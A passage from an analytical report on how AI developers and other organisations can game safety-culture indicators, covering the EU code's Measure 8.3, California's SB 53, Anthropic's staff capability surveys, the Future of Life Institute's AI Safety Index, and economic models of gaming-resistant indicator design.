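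This can happen without manipulation, for example if worried staff doubt that the survey is anonymous. A six-person safety team has good reason to doubt this if the company reports results by team. The American trainee survey can be distorted in the same way, even with its 70% response rule.

Resignations can raise the score even if everyone responds. If half of the uncomfortable staff leave, 600 of the remaining 800 are comfortable, and the true figure rises from 60% to 75%. The company handles concerns the same way as before, but has lost 200 of the people most likely to see a problem with how it does so. The table combines the two effects, assuming response rates don't change after the resignations.

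| Group | Comfortable | Uncomfortable | Share comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Staff who respond | 420 | 120 | 78% |
| All staff after 200 resignations | 600 | 200 | 75% |
| Staff who respond after the resignations | 420 | 60 | 88% |

A regulator that compared the two surveys would see a rise from 78% to 88% and might conclude that the company had improved. The British banking survey could mislead in a similar way whenever a low-scoring bank dropped out. The AI Office would need to know how many people had left and why to detect this effect, but the code does not list staff turnover among its indicators.

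New hires also make the survey results harder to interpret. If the company replaces the 200 leavers with people who have never had a concern to raise, most of them may say they are comfortable raising one because they have not yet tried.

### A busy reporting channel

The number of reports is no better as a measure of safety culture. Staff may leave a channel unused because they are afraid, so it makes sense for the code to treat active use as a good sign. But a developer could increase use by telling staff to raise routine matters through the channel.

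Suppose staff report 12 serious safety concerns a year and the company deals properly with six of them. The company then asks staff to send requests for access to restricted systems through the same channel. It receives 20 of these requests a month and handles all of them. The channel now receives 252 reports a year instead of 12, and the company can truthfully claim that it acted on 98% of them, even though it still neglects half of the serious concerns.

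No earlier case documents padding of exactly this kind, and in English hospitals it was only predicted. Network Rail offers indirect support, since a reminder of the rules there more than doubled the number of injuries that staff and contractors classed as lost-time. How reports are classified can therefore change a safety figure considerably, even if the total number of reports hardly changes.

A manager could also make the company look responsive by quickly replying "thank you, we have passed this on" and marking the report as closed. Under the code, companies are expected to act on reports "appropriately", which partly guards against this, but at first the company itself will judge what is appropriate. Some English ambulance services altered their response times under similar pressure. If a developer promised to close every report in 30 days, an unusual number of closures on days 29 and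 30 would be worth investigating.

The code also gives developers a reason to want fewer reports of the most serious incidents. A company must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved, and about serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. An employee's written report could start that period, so managers might prefer to hear about such incidents in conversation first, or take their time deciding whether the model was involved. Even the prospect of a trip to headquarters had discouraged some Network Rail managers from reporting injuries. A reporting channel could therefore receive many minor reports but miss the most serious ones.

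#### California's internal channel

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models with annual revenue of more than $500 million to have an internal reporting channel. Employees who work on managing the risk of critical safety incidents must be able to report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. It must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in the report.

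SB 53 does not treat heavy use of the reporting channel as a sign of a healthy safety culture, so a company gains nothing by inflating the number of reports. The monthly updates also make it harder to close a report without doing anything, because they go to the person who made the report and knows what the problem was. A company could still send "under review" every month. An engineer who notices a danger but has no role in managing such risks may not be entitled to use the channel.

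### The other five examples

Most of the remaining examples in Measure 8.3 are closer to attestations than to measurements, and a developer could truthfully claim most of them with little effort. The table's second column contains predictions, and the third gives the earlier case that makes each prediction plausible.

| Example | A cheap way to claim it | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders explain the safety framework | Email all staff a link and a short video | Hospitals earned points for handwashing protocols, however often anyone washed their hands |
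| Staff can challenge decisions | Invite objections after managers have fixed the release date | About four in ten British bank staff who spoke up felt that nobody took them seriously |
| Risk staff have sound incentives | Remove product launches from their bonus formula but keep treating objectors as obstructive | At Network Rail, fear and embarrassment seem to have mattered more than bonuses |
| Workers hear about whistleblower protection every year | Send the policy on the last working day of December | Medicare gives hospitals a full year's credit for a practice that they start in December |
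| No retaliation | Move a critic to dull work and record a different reason | Some Network Rail managers gave bad shifts to people who had reported injuries |

In the last row, unlike the others, the company would be breaking its commitment. The code defines retaliation broadly, including negative evaluations and a hostile work environment, but it is hard to prove why a manager moved someone.

### Staff surveys in Anthropic's system cards

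Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has already used staff surveys in safety decisions. It asked staff what a model could do rather than whether they felt free to speak, so these were not culture surveys. But the answers affected what the company's own safety policy required of it, and Anthropic published enough about its methods for outsiders to criticize them.

The policy set a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to argue that the model was aligned or monitored well enough not to pose an unacceptable risk. Anthropic had relied on benchmark tasks to show that its models were below the threshold, but by late 2025 the models were doing too well on these tasks for the company to easily rule out that they had crossed it.

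#### Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a survey of 18 technical staff, most of them recruited from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool. Each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work. Anthropic decided in advance to count the survey as evidence that the model was below the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought it could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was less than threefold.

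None of the 18 participants thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats. The median estimate was a 100% boost, or a doubling. The rule was lenient, since the model would still have passed that part of the rule if eight of the 18 had answered yes. The choice of participants could bias the result in either direction, because heavy users know the model's weaknesses well but may also be unusually enthusiastic about it.

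#### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic relied more on the survey for its next model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, based the decision "primarily" on a survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them believed improvements to the software around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

The first answers had been more divided. Eleven staff said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted all five who had given the higher answers. It had some reason to do so, because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. According to the company, each of the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more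 pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It found that one of the five had never directly answered that the model was below the threshold, so "none of the participants" was inaccurate. The other fifteen participants had put the chance below 50%, some after follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its risk report.

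METR also criticized the survey's design. Staff could see from the title and opening lines that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached the next safety level. The most important question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it.

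Contacting only people who gave high answers can also distort a result, even when every correction is honest. Suppose three of the five had overestimated the model because they misread the question, and three of the other 11 had underestimated it for the same reason. Correcting all six answers would leave the count at five, but correcting only the three high ones would reduce it to two. Directors of American medical training programs face the same temptation when they explain survey questions to residents.

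None of this proves that Anthropic gamed its survey. METR had no reason to think the conversations had put strong pressure on staff, though it saw only summaries. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review and did not. It had also published the original split, without which critics could not have objected to the follow-up. thezvi wondered whether staff had in effect been reminded how important it was not to answer yes, and quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure".

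The follow-up may have affected how the result looked more than what Anthropic decided. Five out of 16 is 31%, so the original answers would have met the "fewer than half" part of Anthropic's rule for Opus 4.5. The company had also promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 within days of the release. That report was the main extra work that crossing the threshold would have required, so Anthropic had less to gain from a favorable survey.

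Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) concluded overall that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. A comparison like this leaves the difficult judgment to the assessment of the stronger model.

#### xAI's planned survey

xAI lists its planned employee survey, which would collect forecasts of AI progress rather than ask about raising concerns, among the kinds of information it may publish. That wording leaves the company free to keep an awkward result to itself.

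### Why gaming may be weaker here

AI developers have less reason to game Measure 8.3 than English hospitals or American residency programs have to game their surveys. The measure sets no pass mark, so a company gains nothing by raising a score just enough to pass. A company with a bad survey result can also emphasize other examples from the list, or stop running surveys. Omitted results may therefore be a bigger problem than inflated ones, as they were when weak hospitals could avoid a low grade by not reporting.

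Staff are also in a stronger position than medical residents, who can rarely change programs without harming their careers. An experienced AI researcher can usually find another job and may be willing to describe the last one in public. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has set up a whistleblower tool, so an employee can contradict a company's account without resigning. A developer that coached hundreds of people on a survey could expect at least one of them to mention it.

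These protections have limits. Employees can only contradict claims they know about, and a company need not show its staff what it has told the AI Office. People who leave may have signed confidentiality agreements, and those who still hold shares have a financial reason to keep quiet. The AI Office may also lack the time to check. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

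The lack of a pass mark could also be temporary. If the AI Office announced that it expected, for example, 75% of staff to be comfortable raising concerns, the developer with 1,000 employees could reach that figure through resignations alone. Even without a pass mark, the measure may affect companies' reputations, because outside raters already use it in public grades.

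## The AI Safety Index as a public grade

The European code does not require AI developers to publish their culture surveys, but outside raters still grade the developers in public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades them twice a year. No regulator acts on these grades, so a company with a poor grade mainly risks its reputation. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

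### How the institute arrives at a grade

The institute's staff collect evidence for each indicator, mostly from documents the companies publish, but also from news reports and test results. They also send each company a questionnaire of about 35 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing, and publish the answers. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best.

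The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so reviewers may disagree about whether a retaliation case outweighs a good whistleblowing policy. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. Individual reviewers' grades stay confidential.

| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
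|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.5 |

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so a better culture raises a company's overall score only a little. If Google DeepMind raised its governance grade from C- (1.7) to B (3.0), its overall score would rise by 1.3 ÷ 6, or about 0.22, to 2.23, still below OpenAI's.

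Small differences in the letter grades mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 appears as a C in the scorecard and as a C+ in the text. Six months earlier, OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+, so the drop to a C in the scorecard comes almost entirely from rounding.

### Which indicators touch culture

Four of the 37 indicators cover whether staff can raise concerns and challenge decisions. The first three in the table belong to the governance domain, and the last belongs to the safety frameworks domain.

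| Indicator | What earns credit | Policy or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policy transparency | Publishing the policy, and ideally figures on how staff use it | Policy, unless a company publishes the figures |
| Whistleblowing policy quality | 29 features, such as anonymous reporting and a ban on retaliation | Policy |
| Reporting culture and track record | Few retaliation cases or leaks, no gagging agreements, leaders who welcome dissent | Practice, as far as outsiders can see it |
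| Risk governance | People and bodies entitled to challenge decisions, and channels for reporting | Mostly policy |

#### Policy quality

The institute gives each of the 29 features up to ten points and groups them into five categories. The overall policy score appears to be the simple average of the categories, so adding a few promises can raise it noticeably. Anthropic scored zero on promises to acknowledge reports within seven days, give feedback within three months and let staff appeal. These are three of the five features in one category, so full marks on each would add 10 ÷ 5 ÷ 5 = 0.4 to its overall policy score, and all three would raise it from 5.7 to 6.9. Staff would benefit if Anthropic kept the promises, but the score would rise whether or not it did.

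Google's 5.6 is based on its questionnaire answers, because it has not published its policy. OpenAI has published its policy and scored slightly lower. On one feature, protection for staff who go to the media after other channels have failed, Google got ten points and OpenAI got five. Google's policy may well be better on this point, but outsiders can check only OpenAI's for gaps. A company could exploit this by describing a private policy generously, although nobody has shown that Google did.

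All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work, for instance by tracking how many reports are anonymous or how often reporters suffer retaliation. They also scored zero for having an outsider certify the systems. These features would do the most to show whether staff trust a policy.

#### Track record

For the track record, the institute's notes on best practice describe a company with no credible retaliation cases in the past two years and an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear." The evidence sheet lists no such survey for any of the nine companies. Unlike the European code, the notes give companies a threshold to aim at. A developer could reach it simply because staff who are afraid to raise concerns don't answer the survey.

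The same notes treat a low number of leaks as a good sign, because it suggests that companies resolve problems internally. Leaks could also be rare because staff are afraid, which is why injury reports were rare at Network Rail.

The cases on record vary in quality, and most have little to do with AI safety. The evidence against Meta is strong because the company enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a critical memoir. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, but gave a different reason for the firing. The Google entries include a sales employee's retaliation claim, which a British judge dismissed.

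The institute also doesn't adjust for company size, whereas injury rates at least account for hours worked. Google has far more employees than Mistral, so it would have more employment disputes even if it treated whistleblowers equally well.

#### Internal challenge

The evidence on risk governance comes mainly from companies' safety frameworks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leaders can overrule it, and a board committee can reverse their decision. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy to more than one recipient, including an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. The institute found no named decision-maker for Google DeepMind.

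These arrangements show who has the right to object, but not how often anyone does or what happens when they do. Some evidence on culture is even more limited. Z.ai's entry describes only one safety team, which the company reports has ten or more technical staff.

Other raters can reach very different conclusions from similar documents. The 2025 rating of safety frameworks gave xAI 75% for speak-up culture based on two sentences, while the Future of Life Institute gave xAI's whistleblowing policy one point out of ten.

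### Whether silence pays

On policy quality, each feature gets zero if neither the questionnaire nor a public document covers it, so a company can't score worse by admitting to a weak policy than by saying nothing. Under Leapfrog's hospital grades, by contrast, a hospital could do better by leaving out a weak result. Companies also get credit for returning the questionnaire, which is one of the ten indicators of information sharing.

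Companies that answer the AI Safety Index survey can still be selective, because the instructions allow them to skip any question. Z.ai skipped the whole section on whistleblowing. It got credit for taking part but no points for its whistleblowing policy.

Candor can also attract criticism from the reviewers, who set the grades. OpenAI disclosed that outside safety tests of its model had finished only after broad use inside the company. The Index's recommendations for OpenAI now include assessing such risks before broad internal use. xAI did not return the questionnaire and received no such recommendation, though reviewers may have marked it down for its silence in other ways.

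Having no reported cases of retaliation may help a company's track record. Reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had none. Some saw too little to evaluate, and others gave weight to the clean record. All three failed the governance domain, so a clean record did not make up for not having a published policy. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, even though its parent company had fired a woman who publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. Its code of ethics, which bans retaliation, may have earned it some credit.

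### Company responses over three editions

Three of the seven companies covered in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* returned its questionnaire. Five of eight did so for the December 2025 edition, and five of nine in 2026. The table gives each company's governance grade and whether it returned the questionnaire.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
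|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A-, no | B-, yes | B, yes |
| OpenAI | C-, yes | C+, yes | C, yes |
| Google DeepMind | D, no | C-, yes | C-, yes |
| Meta | D-, no | D, no | D+, yes |
| xAI | C-, yes | D, yes | F, no |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+, yes | D, yes | F, yes |
| DeepSeek | D+, no | D, no | F, no |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | D+, no | D-, no |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | F, no |

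Google DeepMind's grade rose when the company began to respond, and xAI's grade fell when that company stopped. But Anthropic got its best grade without responding. The grades are also hard to compare over time, because some reviewers changed and the institute moved its lobbying indicator out of this domain after the first of these editions.

#### Changes the index may have caused

The clearest effect of the index is that companies have answered its questionnaire. By December 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both used it to share details of their whistleblowing policies.

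The index may also have helped persuade Anthropic to publish its policy. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their policies, under a heading about raising future scores "with relatively modest effort". Anthropic promised a public version by December and had published one by June 2026, but the other three companies had not.

Anthropic may have had other reasons for its decision. It had publicly supported California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers. The European code also mentions putting such a policy on the company's website as one way to make it available to workers. Neither requires publication, so the index may also have mattered, but the timing alone doesn't show which of these influenced the decision.

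There is no reason to treat Anthropic's publication of its policy as gaming. The policy bans retaliation, and staff can now hold the company to its exact words. Journalists and job applicants can also compare it with OpenAI's. It would be gaming if Anthropic had published the policy for the grade and then ignored it, but there is no evidence of that. Anthropic's governance grade rose only from B- to B, so the company gained little from publishing.

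#### Changes with other causes

OpenAI published its policy after journalists revealed that it had been using highly restrictive non-disparagement terms. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, before the first edition of the index appeared.

New law probably explains Meta's plans better than the index does. Meta says it is developing a way for staff to report "any specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which closely follows the wording of SB 53. Reviewers also linked a leadership reshuffle at Meta to its changing attitude to risk. The reshuffle could explain why Meta returned the questionnaire in 2026 after ignoring it twice.

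The index did not stop companies from weakening a more important commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the last two editions. Reviewers praised the framework's detail and its provision for outside reviews, and may have thought these outweighed the weaker pledge. A reader who saw only the grade would not know that the pledge had changed.

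In the online summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute continues to recommend improvements, advising Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to establish and publicize a whistleblowing policy. A company could do that quickly by copying another company's policy. The institute's advice to Meta, to bring its culture into line with its policy, is harder to satisfy just by publishing a document.

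### Limitations and objections

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also warns that its focus on documents may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The reviewers concluded that what companies promise is "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", which is a serious problem for indicators based mostly on promises.

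Comparing companies across countries is also difficult. The institute acknowledged in 2025 that its method was rather Western-centric and could lower the scores of Chinese companies, which have less of a tradition of publishing their own rules. It has since given reviewers background on Chinese regulation. China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers, which may partly explain the Chinese companies' low scores on whistleblowing.

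In October 2025 the institute issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. The indicator has little bearing on safety culture, but a company could reasonably object to a rater that scores support for its own campaign.

Some companies used the questionnaire to raise objections. OpenAI disputed a question about which forms of retaliation its policy explicitly prohibits, arguing that the policy bans retaliation in general and that the law already defines the term to include dismissal and demotion. The institute gave OpenAI full marks on that feature. Meta said it kept its full policy private because all its personnel can read it and its public code of conduct summarizes it. That may be enough for Meta's staff, but outsiders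 can't check the policy's terms.

### What departures and leaks can show

Former employees can describe a company's culture without its approval, and the index counts departures linked to safety as evidence about reporting culture. The evidence cutoff for the 2026 edition was June 3, so the index missed several prominent cases.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. The estimate was Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's reply to Coxon.

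David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

Robinson's testimony bears more directly on safety culture than Coxon's. Coxon mainly complained that the companies were taking unacceptable risks, which can happen even at a company where researchers are free to object. Robinson criticized the culture itself and had worked on the documents that outsiders use to judge OpenAI's safety. Both gave up their jobs, which makes their criticism more credible than a favorable answer on a company questionnaire.

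Neither can show how many colleagues agree. People who resign publicly are unusual, and those who stay may be more satisfied or have more to lose. The number of public departures is also ambiguous, like the number of incident reports in a hospital. Several critics leaving one company may mean that its culture is bad or that its staff are unusually free to speak, so the lack of similar departures from DeepSeek is very weak evidence about its culture.

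The concern may be more widespread. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

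"Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff. The report is mainly about fear of the models, not fear of speaking up. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal, so at least some felt able to discuss the danger at work. A culture survey could therefore find that most employees are comfortable raising concerns even when employees think the company is about to do something reckless.

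In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit. If many do, their resignations could raise the scores in companies' next staff surveys.

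## Indicator designs that resist gaming, and what they cost

Several of the designs described so far made gaming easy, because an organization could raise its score with a briefing, a document or a loosely interpreted "yes" answer. A small model illustrates which changes to an indicator would help most, though its numbers are invented.

### The mix of improvement and gaming

Suppose an AI developer can raise its safety culture score by real improvement, e, or by gaming, g. A unit of improvement adds one point, and a unit of gaming adds m points:

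score = e + m·g

The developer gains b for every point, whether in money, reputation or lighter supervision. Both activities cost effort, and each extra unit costs more than the one before. The number k sets how costly gaming is:

cost = e²/2 + k·g²/2

The developer does more of each activity until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. The next unit of improvement costs e and brings in b, so the developer stops at e = b. The next unit of gaming costs k·g and brings in b·m, so g = b·m/k. The score is then b + b·m²/k, and the share of it that comes from real improvement is:

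real share = k ÷ (k + m²)

If m = 2 and k = 1, only 20% of the rise in the score is real. If tougher checks make gaming four times as hard (k = 4), the real share rises to 50%.

The stakes, b, do not appear in this formula. Doubling the penalty for a low score doubles both real improvement and gaming. To change the real share, the regulator has to make gaming harder (raise k) or make it count for less (lower m). Halving m raises the real share as much as quadrupling k.

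Better checks also lower scores. With b = 10 and k = 1, the developer does 10 units of improvement and 20 of gaming, and scores 50. If better checks raise k to 4, it still does 10 units of improvement but only 5 of gaming, and scores 20. Someone who saw only the scores would think that safety had become much worse.

### When gaming takes time from safety work

The model so far assumes that gaming never takes time away from real work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) covers the case where a worker's tasks compete for the same attention and the employer can measure only some of them. A stronger incentive for the measured tasks then draws effort away from the others, so a fixed wage can work better than a bonus.

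The same idea fits gaming. Suppose the same few people at the developer do the safety work and prepare for the survey, so that more of one makes the other harder. Suppose also that they care about safety and would do 10 units of improvement without any reward. With m = 2 and k = 1, they choose e and g to get the most from:

10·e + b·(e + 2g) − (e²/2 + g²/2 + 0.75·e·g)

| Stakes (b) | Real improvement | Gaming | Score |
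|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 10 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 34.3 |
| 15 | 5.7 | 25.7 | 57.1 |

Modest stakes help here because improving safety is still a better use of staff time than gaming the score. Once b exceeds 6, gaming becomes worthwhile and takes time away from safety work. At b = 15 the score is the highest in the table, but staff do less for safety than they would with no score.

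Nobody has measured these quantities for a real organization, so the model does not show where the harmful range begins. England's waiting-time targets had high stakes and still seem to have shortened waits. The English eye hospital that cancelled follow-up appointments to see new patients on time is closer to the bottom row.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure to different people. For a safety culture score, that could mean the people who handle staff concerns have no responsibility for the survey result.

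### Uncertain weights

If people know exactly what counts, they can work on that and nothing else. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, asked whether it helps to leave them uncertain about what counts.

Suppose a hospital manager has 10 hours to divide between getting staff to report errors and fixing what they report. If the regulator scores only reporting, the manager spends all 10 hours on it. If the regulator instead tosses a coin after the work is done to decide which task to score, spending all 10 hours on one task gives a score of 10 or 0, while splitting the time evenly guarantees a 5. Both average 5, but a manager who dislikes risk will split the time.

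The result depends on that dislike of risk, since someone indifferent to risk would be just as happy to bet on one task. It also matters that the two tasks are worth more together than apart. That holds here, because a report that nobody follows up does little good. People who dislike risk also want compensation for bearing it. In Ederer, Holden and Meyer's analysis, uncertainty beats the best predictable scheme only when balance between the tasks is valuable enough to justify that compensation.

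### Less weight on data that people can manipulate

A different approach is to publish the rule but give the score less weight in decisions. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, modeled a decision-maker who wants to judge each person's true quality from a number that the person can inflate. People differ both in quality and in how able or willing they are to game the number, so a high score may reflect either high quality or more gaming. If everyone gamed equally, the decision-maker could subtract the same amount from every score and lose no information.

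The more a decision depends on a score, the more people inflate the score. In the paper's main numerical example, a naive decision-maker gives the score a weight of 1, which would be right if nobody gamed it. One who repeatedly adjusts the weight in response to people's behavior settles at about 0.68. But the best weight is lower still, at about 0.59. At that weight people game less, so the scores become more informative, and the decision-maker will be tempted to raise the weight to 0.74. The method works only if the decision-maker does not raise it.

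The paper's formula also gives the average squared error of each approach. If the decision-maker corrects for average inflation, a weight of 1 gives an error of 1.00, which is no better than ignoring the scores. The careful adjuster's error is 0.32, and the lowest possible is 0.29. In this example, most of the benefit therefore comes from noticing that people game the score at all.

It can add much more if the worst performers are also the most eager to game. Frankel and Kartik show that, in an extreme case, the careful adjuster does barely better than someone who ignores the data, while the best rule is almost perfectly accurate. Safety data may show a similar tendency, since the building contractors with the worst safety climate also left the most injuries out of their logs.

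In the model, all effort to raise the score is gaming, and the only goal is accurate judgment. A regulator who also hopes the score will lead to real improvement has a reason to give it more weight than the model implies. The result still supports what some raters already do. NHS England gives staff's answers about raising concerns only a small weight in a trust's score, and Leapfrog has sharply cut the weight of its self-reported safe practices.

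### Rules that make improvement the easiest route

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) asked when a scoring rule can make honest effort the best way to score well. In their model, people have limited effort to divide among several activities, each of which raises one or more of the features the evaluator can see.

Suppose a developer's score depends on a staff survey and on how many safety reports it resolves. An hour spent fixing real problems raises both measures by 2 points. An hour spent coaching staff on their survey answers raises only the survey measure, by 3 points, and an hour spent closing reports unread raises only the resolution measure, also by 3. If only the survey counts, the developer gains more by coaching (3 points) than by fixing problems (2 points). If the score is the sum of both measures, an hour of fixing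 problems adds 4 points and an hour of either trick adds 3, so the developer fixes problems.

If each trick raised its own figure by 5, no choice of weights would help. The developer could match the figures from an hour of real work with 24 minutes of coaching and 24 minutes of closing reports, leaving 12 minutes spare. Under the paper's general condition, a rule can reward an activity only if people cannot produce the same visible results with less effort. When such a rule exists, a simple weighted sum is enough.

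The evaluator has to know roughly how effort turns into results, and few regulators do. But they can still use the condition to test any set of indicators, by asking whether a company could fake all of them at once for less than it would cost to do the work. Medicare's 25 statements are weak by that test, since a person willing to tick one box falsely can tick the next just as easily.

### Payroll data in American nursing homes

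Medicare has tried to make its one-to-five-star ratings of American nursing homes harder to game. The ratings depend partly on how many nursing hours a home provides per resident. Until 2018, homes reported these hours themselves on a form at their roughly yearly inspection, and the figures covered only the two weeks before it. A home that expected an inspection could bring in extra staff for those two weeks or report more hours than it had provided.

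The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required the government to collect staffing data that auditors could check against payroll. Since July 2016, nursing homes have had to submit staff hours for every day of the year, and these data replaced the old form in the star ratings in April 2018. The government audits a sample of homes and gives the lowest staffing rating to those with serious discrepancies.

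In July 2018 the journalist Jordan Rau compared the two sources for Kaiser Health News and the *New York Times*. Seven in ten homes had lower staffing in the payroll data than in their own earlier reports, and the average drop was 12%. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019), in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, found that staffing rose before and during inspections and fell afterwards. At weekends, residents got an average of 17 fewer minutes of registered nurse time per day.

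This is good evidence that the old figures made the homes look better staffed than they usually were, but it does not show how much of the 12% came from dishonest reporting. A home that had more staff than usual in the two weeks before its inspection reported them correctly, and the two systems also counted hours differently. As in the model, ratings based on better data could fall without any change in residents' care.

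The new system's payroll records show that a nurse was paid for a shift, but not whether the nurse answered residents' calls. The system also introduced a cut-off under which homes with no registered nurse on seven or more days in a quarter got one star for staffing. The government tightened this to four days in 2019. A home near the limit therefore has a reason to pay a registered nurse for a few hours on days when it would otherwise have none, though this may still benefit residents.

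Other parts of the rating still relied on the homes' own reports. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) checked reports of falls with major injuries against Medicare's hospital claims and found that the homes had reported only about 58% of these falls. Some omissions may have been mistakes, but a regulator who verifies one number should not assume that the others have become accurate.

Payroll data are hard to falsify because employers keep them for another purpose. A nursing home that reports a nurse it doesn't employ would also have to falsify wage and tax records. No comparable record shows whether employees are afraid to speak up, so designers of culture indicators have to look for the closest substitutes, such as the dates when an engineer raised an objection and when the company released the model anyway.

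### Changing who asks and what they ask

Staff may tell an outsider things that they would not tell their employer. The outside surveys of British, Australian and Norwegian firms all produced plenty of unflattering answers, but none was compared with an internal survey at the same firms, so the evidence is only suggestive. An outsider who can punish the organization may also get less candid answers than the organization itself would, as the case of the medical residents in Virginia suggests. It seems safest for one body to run the survey and another to hold the power to penalize. Outside surveys require fees, and they may not continue if the funding is unreliable. The British board closed when it could no longer count on its members' money.

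Changing a survey's questions each year makes it harder for managers to coach staff on the answers. Suppose a survey has 12 topics and covers four of them each year, drawn at random. A manager who coaches staff on last year's four topics will, on average, prepare them for only 1.3 of this year's. Rotation does not stop a manager from telling staff to answer every question favorably, as one American program director did. It also makes trends harder to follow, because a fall from 70% to 65% means little if the questions have changed. A survey could keep half of its questions fixed and rotate the rest. If scores rose on the fixed questions but not on the new ones, coaching would be a likely explanation.

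Interviews with randomly chosen staff can show whether a survey has missed unhappy employees. Suppose a developer reports that 78% of respondents are comfortable raising concerns, but the true figure for all staff is 60%. An assessor interviews 50 people drawn at random from the payroll, and 30 say they are comfortable. If the true figure were 78%, there would be less than a 1% chance of 30 or fewer saying so.

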